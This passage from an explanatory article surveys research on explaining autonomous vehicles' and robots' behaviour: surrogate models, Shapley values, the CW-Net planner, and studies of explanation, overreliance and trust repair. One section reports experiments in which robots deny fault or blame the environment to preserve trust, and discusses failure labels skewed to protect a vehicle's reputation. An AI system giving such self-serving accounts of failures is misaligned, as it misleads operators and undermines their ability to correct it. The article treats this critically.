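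Operators often ask "why" because they want to change something, and prediction from past flights is not enough for that. The five taxi networks, for example, were perfectly predictable until the task became longer. For routine use, a surrogate can supply a description that gives no reason: "On all 200 earlier flights, the drone turned back at 3 kilometres with 40 per cent battery." This is as useful for planning an ordinary flight as "The drone turned back because its battery was low", and it doesn't suggest that a bigger battery will extend the range.

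### A surrogate for two vessels on a river

The clearest working example of a surrogate is the marine system by Gavriilidis and colleagues (2022). In their example of what it was meant to explain, an underwater vehicle interrupts a journey and surfaces for a position fix without reporting why. An experienced operator can think of several possible reasons, but a novice may not think of any.

The 2023 version used ten simulated missions by two uncrewed surface vessels. The missions lasted 22.5 minutes on average and produced 5,056 instances. Each instance paired a vessel's behaviour with five features: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective was unchanged, and whether the vessel had found an obstacle. The six behaviours were waiting, travelling, surveying, holding position, travelling on a revised route and avoiding an obstacle.

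They compared five kinds of classifier and chose a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the features to predict a behaviour. It correctly predicted 89.8 per cent of behaviours in the simulations and 99 per cent of 1,331 instances with real vessels on the Charles River in Boston.

A rise in accuracy from simulation to reality is unusual. One likely reason is that the vessels never held position during the river trial, and in the simulations holding position was one of the behaviours the tree confused with others. The trial is good evidence that the surrogate predicts the vessels' behaviour on missions of this kind, but it did not test whether the vessels' decision logic used the same features as the tree.

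In the simulations, the tree mixed up travelling, surveying and holding position because the type of progress did not always match the behaviour. It also missed cases in which a vessel found an obstacle but still continued with its objective. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that both errors arose because the vessels' software used an internal state that the five features did not include. A neural network can learn far more complicated rules than a small tree, yet it scored almost exactly the same, at 89.9 per cent. The limit was therefore probably in the recorded features and not in the tree, which supports their explanation.

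One of the four example scenarios contains a false explanation. The vessel had already begun its survey, but the recorded type of progress led the tree to predict a different behaviour, and the software explained the predicted behaviour instead. If the vessel reports its current behaviour, software can easily catch this kind of mistake by withholding any explanation whose behaviour doesn't match. The same check would miss an explanation that gives the right behaviour but the wrong reason.

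The surrogate's reasons have some independent support. Before collecting data, the team interviewed an expert at SeeByte, the company that developed the decision software, and drew a rough decision tree from the answers. They used this tree to choose which states to record. The interview is better evidence than the 99 per cent figure that obstacles and objectives drive the vessels' behaviour. But it also means the surrogate relied partly on inside knowledge, and a team without such an expert might leave out an important feature.

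### What Shapley values describe

A decision tree is small enough to read, but a neural network used as a surrogate would itself need explaining. Gavriilidis and colleagues therefore also tried Shapley values, a widely used measure of how much each feature contributes to a model's output.

The method comes from game theory, where it shares out a payoff among players who have earned it together. To apply it to a model, software works out the model's average output when it knows only some of the features, and then how much that average changes when it learns one more. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every order in which the software could add the features. For feature i out of n,

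φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output.

In the drone example, suppose each surrogate outputs 1 for "turn back" and 0 for "carry on", with an average of 0.2 over the logs. The first surrogate uses only the battery. To calculate v, the software fills in each unknown feature with values taken at random from other records. Learning that the battery is at 40 per cent raises the output from 0.2 to 1, and learning the distance changes nothing, so the Shapley value is 0.8 for the battery and 0 for the distance. For the second surrogate, which uses only distance, the values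 are reversed.

Both calculations are correct, and both surrogates reproduce every flight. But the Shapley values describe the surrogate that the engineers happened to train, so they cannot show which rule the drone follows. The engineers could instead calculate v by filling in an unknown feature only from records that match the known ones. In these logs, 40 per cent battery always goes with 3 kilometres, so either feature alone raises the output to 1, and each gets 0.4. The result is the same for both surrogates, so the engineers can no longer tell even which feature their surrogate uses.

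Oh and Jin describe this situation as a chain in which the surrogate approximates the system and the explanation approximates the surrogate. Engineers can test the first link by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the system's actions, and the second by checking that the explanation matches the surrogate's computation. Even perfect scores on both tests would not establish whether the surrogate works in the same way as the system. That requires other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory of how the system works.

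The second link can also be weak. In three of the river scenarios, the features identified using Shapley values differed from those Gavriilidis and colleagues report for the tree.

| What the vessel was doing | Features the tree used | Features credited by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling to the launch point | Type of progress, current objective, same objective | Mainly current objective |
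| Starting a survey (false explanation) | Type of progress, current objective, same objective | Current objective only |
| Surveying | Type of progress | Type of progress, current objective, same objective |

In the case with the false explanation, the feature "type of progress" caused the error but received no credit. An engineer who looked only at the Shapley values would have started with the wrong feature.

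Such mismatches can arise even when the calculation is exact. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Changing the first feature alone would change the output, while changing the second alone would not. But the first feature's Shapley value is 0, because it averages two changes that cancel out. Fixing the first feature at 1 before the second raises the average output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Fixing the second feature first raises the average to 1.25, and then fixing the first lowers it by 0.25, to 1. The second feature has a Shapley value of 0.25, although it is irrelevant to the output in this case. Létoffé and colleagues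 trace the problem to the choice of v and propose a replacement based on which features are enough to guarantee the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. For models as flexible as neural networks, a user with only Shapley values cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in a feature. This is a worst-case result, and the values may work well for a particular model. A simpler way to find out is to change the feature and run the model again. Engineers can do this with a surrogate on any laptop, but to learn about the drone itself, they have to run its software or fly it.

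### A planner that decides through concepts

The alternative is to change the decision logic so that people can read part of it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with a test car from the robotaxi company Motional. The journal *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. Their system, CW-Net (short for Concept-Wrapper Network), sits inside the planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path. It works in four steps:

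1. The first part of the planner condenses data from cameras and laser scanners into an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net classifies this summary into labelled concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses these concepts to choose a path.
4. A screen shows the concepts to the person in the driver's seat.

CW-Net differs from a surrogate in its third step, because the planner has to act on the concepts that CW-Net produces, whereas a surrogate's reasons play no part in the vehicle's decision. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and made it imitate the original planner's decisions so that the car would drive as before. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account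 of the work, that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent.

This design makes the explanations faithful to the planner that contains CW-Net. If the car still drove with the original planner, CW-Net would be an outside model that fits the planner well, and the drone argument would apply to it too.

A faithful concept can also be false. In the preprint, CW-Net's precision was 23 per cent and its recall 77 per cent. It usually detected a concept that was present in the scene, but its reports of a concept matched the labels less than a quarter of the time. For the cyclist concept, precision was 0.00. Precision may be low partly because many of the concepts are rare.

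Because the precision is low, a driver should not take "approaching stopped vehicle" as evidence that there is a stopped vehicle. The message may still be the true reason for the braking, if the planner reacted to a vehicle that wasn't there. But engineers chose the message as a label for a number inside the planner. If that number is often high when no stopped vehicle is present, something else must also raise it, and the label describes it only loosely.

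### The traffic cone and the cyclist

In the road tests, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The concepts on the screen indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

Removing the cone refuted the driver's belief but did not suggest another reason. CW-Net supplied a possible reason that someone watching from outside would probably not have thought of, because the road was empty.

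The cyclist case was more serious. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver reasonably concluded that it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that emergency braking stopped the car. The driver became more careful after learning that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account.

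A surrogate trained on these runs would have fitted every run and correctly predicted that the car stops for cyclists. But the operator would not have known that the car was relying on emergency braking each time, with no backup if it failed.

CW-Net did not reveal what stopped the car either. Its concepts come from the planner, but a separate emergency braking system stopped the car, as the researchers found in a later analysis. The cyclist case contradicts Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The preprint describes another counterexample, a fourth case that Kenny and colleagues dropped because the trajectory generator, another component, turned out to have caused the braking. In a further case, about nearby vehicles, they used a version of CW-Net that ran alongside the planner without influencing it, so that explanation was not guaranteed to be faithful.

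The road tests put a safety driver in only a handful of situations, too few to show how often CW-Net corrects a mistaken belief, so the researchers also ran experiments online. In the preprint, they measured how far 120 participants agreed with the driver's wrong belief about the car. This is a narrow test, because someone can give up a wrong belief without gaining a correct one. For the published version, MIT News describes larger online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas. In these, people predicted the car's behaviour, which is closer to what a driver needs to do, and the explanations significantly improved their predictions.

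An explanation of the whole vehicle has to cover every component that can issue a command. On the survey vehicle, the command to surface might come from the mission software, a battery monitor or a separate safety timer, and a planner with readable logic would explain only the mission software's commands. Recording which component issued the final command takes one line in the log, and the operator should read that line before trying to explain any component's behavior.

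## What explanations do for the people who receive them

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it does, researchers show people failures with and without explanations and measure outcomes such as these:

- finding the cause, which means naming what went wrong;
- choosing the remedy, which means naming or doing what would put it right;
- rejecting a wrong explanation, which means keeping to a correct judgement when the system's statement is mistaken;
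- trust, which is how much confidence people report having in the system.

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Overreliance means accepting a system's incorrect statement, often despite having first judged correctly. An operator who accepts every statement from the survey vehicle's software will identify the right cause only when the classifier does, and may report high trust throughout.

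Trusting a system also differs from relying on it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used a chatbot that failed. Human-like responses and explanations restored stated trust about equally well, but people who got explanations were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

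### Which information helps

Das and colleagues, who trained a model to explain a household robot's failures, first tested what such an explanation should contain. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The other 70 were in five groups of 13 to 15. Everyone watched animations of six failures without explanations and named the cause and remedy for each. They then did the same for twelve more failures with their group's type of explanation.

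| Group | What people read when the target object was hidden |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view |
| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning the objects in front of it but could not find the right one |
| Failed action, context and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the right object because it is hidden from view |

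Das and colleagues measured how much each group improved on its own unaided score. Explanations with context improved people's ability to find the cause significantly more than no explanation did, and more than explanations without context. Explanations without context gave only the failed action, which people could usually see in the animation, and not the reason it failed.

The group that got both context and history did best. However, all the significant differences that Das and colleagues report for history are in comparison with no explanation, so the evidence that history adds anything beyond context is weaker.

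The fullest explanations significantly improved participants' diagnosis of both visible failures and failures inside the robot, such as a controller error, which leave nothing to see in the room. They significantly improved the choice of remedy only for the internal failures. Explanations might help even more with a survey vehicle at depth, which an operator cannot see at all, although ship's engineers know far more about their machine than these participants knew about the robot.

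### Scripted and model-written explanations

The researchers had written all those explanations by hand. In a second study, they compared these scripted explanations with ones written by their trained model. They analysed the answers of 41 people in three groups of 12 to 15. When failures occurred in the simulated office, one group got no explanation, one got a scripted explanation and one got a model-written explanation.

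Model-written texts clearly helped people find the cause. The improvement over no explanation was only a trend for the remedy (p = 0.060), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. Scripted texts passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for the remedy (p = 0.038). The two kinds of text did not differ significantly on either measure, and Das and colleagues conclude that they are equally effective.

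Groups this small cannot support that conclusion. With about 14 people in each, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). The result for finding the cause is compatible with either kind of text being better by about 0.7 standard deviations, which would matter in practice. To show that the texts are equally good, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then show that the true difference is smaller. If they chose a quarter of a standard deviation, they would need about 270 people in each group.

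The comparison also favoured the model, because Das and colleagues trained ten versions, picked the one that did best on the office failures, and then showed people explanations of those same failures. A version chosen without knowledge of the office would probably have made more mistakes.

### More detail and repeated failures

People in these studies only had to name a remedy, but in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people had to carry one out. Each person worked with a physical robot that put household objects on a shelf, and helped it when it failed. The robot's short explanation named the failed action, the medium one added the cause, and the full one also added the last successful action. Each explanation ended with a request for help.

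The benefit depended on the kind of failure. When the robot could not pick up an object in the first round, everyone who heard the short or the full explanation solved the problem. When it could not place an object on the shelf, 2 of 11 people succeeded with the short explanation and 20 of 33 with the full one. The object belonged on a lower shelf beyond the robot's reach, and the researchers think those who failed put it on the upper shelf.

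Part of this gain may have come from a clearer request. After the short explanation, the robot said "Place it for me," while after the full one it asked people to put the object in the place it could not reach. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the cause from the benefit of knowing what to do. This is a reason to give operators a specific check as well as a cause.

More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short explanation, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the full one. Khanna and colleagues suggest extra information can hinder people if it doesn't point to a solution. But the short and medium groups differed by three people, and only the difference between medium and full was statistically significant.

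Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three levels, even though the full explanation more than tripled the success rate for placing failures. A team that chose its wording by satisfaction ratings could easily have missed that improvement.

The experiment ran for four rounds, and one group heard the full explanation once and short ones after that. In the last round, 7 of the 11 people in this group solved the placing failure, compared with 2 of 11 who had only heard short explanations and 8 of 11 who still heard the full one. This suggests people remember a good explanation, so an experienced operator may need only shorter explanations. The evidence is weak, because only 4 of the 11 people in the first group had succeeded one round earlier.

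### Accepting a wrong verdict

The scripted explanations in these experiments were correct. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested what people do when the classifier is wrong. The classes were attacks on a drone's communications, not failures, but the operator similarly had to decide whether to accept a label based on many measurements.

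The 57 participants were split into three groups of 19. The first group saw only the classifier's verdict. The second also had a dashboard with charts showing how much each measurement contributed, what would have changed the verdict, and the effect of altering a value. The third could get the same information by asking a language model, which replied in prose. All participants judged the same 20 alerts, once before using the interface and once after. The classifier was right about 14 of the alerts and wrong about six.

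| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Wrong first decision corrected when the classifier was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Correct first decision kept when the classifier was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. The dashboard group scored slightly higher than that and the conversation group scored about the same, so most of the gain could have come from agreeing more often.

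The last row of the table covers cases where people had been right and the classifier was wrong. People who saw only the verdict kept their own answer more than half the time, while those who used the language model kept theirs about one time in nine. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the language model's coherent prose made uncertainty less noticeable and its verdicts easier to accept.

This difference did not show in the ratings. Average trust was 4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the dashboard, and the ratings for understanding were also close. People found the conversation somewhat more useful but did not make better decisions with it.

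The experiment is limited evidence about operators because participants needed experience with AI or machine learning but may not have been working drone operators, who might know which readings to doubt. The researchers also chose alerts for which the classifier's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so the study does not test the effect of a well-calibrated probability. The significance tests compare all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the overall fall in self-reliance.

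### When people can see the mistake

People judge a wrong explanation differently when they can compare it with a scene they can see. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically and safely in all three, but the explanation was either accurate, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the action and the reason. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the display might give a cyclist as the reason, or report that the car was merging to the right.

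| Average rating, from 0 to 10 unless stated | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Share who would rely on it and not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Participants became less confident in the car's driving, which surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. But the participants' reaction may have been reasonable. If a car reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, it may have misidentified what was in the road, and a similar error could affect its driving next time.

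This reasoning works only if the explanation comes from the system that controls the vehicle. The survey vehicle's classifier is separate from its decision logic. If the classifier attributes a failure to the thruster and the thruster turns out to be working, the operator has learned something about the classifier but nothing about how well the vehicle navigates. An operator who doesn't know they are separate could lose confidence in a vehicle that works well.

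The drone and car experiments are compatible. Anyone who can drive can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but even people with technical training find it hard to judge an odd pattern in a drone's network traffic. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. The car study also made errors unusually easy to notice, because people saw the same scene with different explanations. It measured their ratings, not whether they would have taken over in time. Its participants were under 24 on average, and many were students.

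A survey operator's situation is more like that of the drone participants. The vehicle is out of sight, and the operator often has little information besides the telemetry the classifier used to produce its label.

### Restoring trust after a failure

Much of the research on robot failures is about how to win back people's trust, often through what the robot says afterwards, such as an apology, a promise or an explanation.

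An explanation can help when the system had a good reason for what it did. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people fought fires in a computer game with a robot partner that at one point did not come when called. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others were told that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Right after the refusal, trust fell in both groups from about 8 to between 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. By the end it had recovered to 7.9 with the explanation and 6.2 without, so measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed the benefit.

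Trust can also rise when people learn almost nothing. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. After a failure, the robot said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the exact fault. When it had put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it made either statement than if it stayed silent. Trust was not significantly lower after the vague statement than after the exact one, even though the robot also corrected its mistake after naming the fault. Only the exact statement would help anyone repair the robot, so trust ratings are a poor way to choose between the two statements.

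Some of the effect that researchers attribute to explanations may come from the robot's actions. In an online experiment, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, asked 162 people to read about a robot that could not do as it was told. People reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot found an alternative and explained itself than when it did neither. But each version with an explanation also included the alternative, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of explaining from the effect of finding an alternative.

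Explanations do not make up for continued failure. World Economic Forum (2023) reports a study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which no strategy fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) similarly found that success and failure affected trust more than anything the robot expressed afterwards. A vehicle that surfaces early on every dive deserves less trust, even if its software explains the cause well.

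### The temptation to blame the environment

People tend to look for the cause of a robot's failure either inside the robot or outside it, according to the attribution theory that *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) applies to robots. An explanation can steer them towards one or the other. In Bai and Chen's *Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations* (2024), a robot departed from a person's directions in a navigation task, then blamed an external factor, its own ability or its own integrity, or gave no explanation. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, blaming external factors restored trust best, and blaming integrity was the least effective explanation.

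*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a simulated hospital. In each of 60 rounds, people either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by hand. After a failed delivery, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. One was a denial, in which the robot said it had made no mistake and blamed, for example, the room information it had received. The researchers used a statistical model to infer from people's choices whether their trust was high or low, and to estimate how each message changed it.

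| Message after a failure | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial preserved trust best but never repaired it. The estimates come from only 16 people, so the small gap between denial and a short explanation is weak evidence of a real difference.

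The scoring in this experiment also shows why preserving trust can be the wrong goal. A successful delivery by the robot on its own earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery with a person steering earned 30. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so letting it deliver on its own earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. People would have scored better by steering it every time, but the messages that kept trust high encouraged them to keep letting it deliver on its own.

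Other experiments are less favourable to shifting blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises studies in which an apology that accepted blame restored trust better than a denial, and denial sometimes did worse than no response. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. People may react badly to a flat denial but well to a plausible outside cause, which a cause class supplies.

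If "environment" is on the list of causes, a company that judges its explanations by how much people trust its vehicles has a reason to favour that class. It could do so without falsifying any labels. If weed jams the survey vehicle's propeller, for example, a labelling rule that reserves "thruster fault" for broken parts lets the company assign the failure to the environment. A classifier trained under that rule could have excellent accuracy and still classify failures as environmental when a guard around the propeller would have prevented them.

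An explanation can also protect the vehicle's reputation by leaving out a possible fault, such as a problem with the thruster. Mentioning only the strong current is easy to defend because it is the most likely cause, even when the thruster is more important to check.

In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a partner led people into danger and then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the faster, riskier route. The first explanation repaired every aspect of trust, while the second repaired only people's view of its ability. A company whose vehicle took a risk by design would therefore also gain from presenting the result as a sensor fault.

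None of these experiments shows that a company labels failures this way. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to shift blame from a robot that is at fault, but consider denial acceptable when it is true. A survey team can check the labels against what technicians find on deck. If many failures labelled "environment" turn out to be thruster faults, and few environmental failures are labelled as thruster faults, someone outside the company should review the labelling rule and the training data.

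### Remedies for overreliance

Showing people the raw evidence is not enough to keep them from giving up correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues think the telemetry on their dashboard may have encouraged people to inspect the data, which would fit that group's higher self-reliance. But dashboard users still gave up more correct answers than people who saw only the verdict.

The evidence has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A screen with sixty channels of telemetry would probably take too much effort to check. A single chart of the thrust the vehicle commanded and the electric current the motor drew might be easy enough, because an engineer could see at a glance whether the thruster had behaved normally.

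Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they accept an answer. For example, operators might have to enter their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's. According to *AI Watchdog*, in single decisions such steps have reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have. But in a study where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, three versions failed, especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

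The drone experiment is another reason for caution. Its participants recorded a decision before they used the interface, but those who talked to the language model still abandoned nearly nine in ten of their correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Because every group decided first, the experiment cannot show whether overreliance would have been worse without that step.

The interface can also prompt operators to say why the system might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this prompt reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. Operators who have to answer the same question after every minor departure from the plan may soon type anything to get past it.

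In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw a complete solution.

Afroogh and colleagues recommend putting less effort into explaining opaque systems after the fact and more into having experts verify their outputs. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the advice suits a vehicle that is back on deck. The software could prompt the operator for a diagnosis only when the leading causes call for different actions, which would keep interruptions rare. If the operator suspects the thruster and the classifier ranks the current as the most likely cause, the team can run the thruster for a few minutes before deciding which diagnosis to accept.
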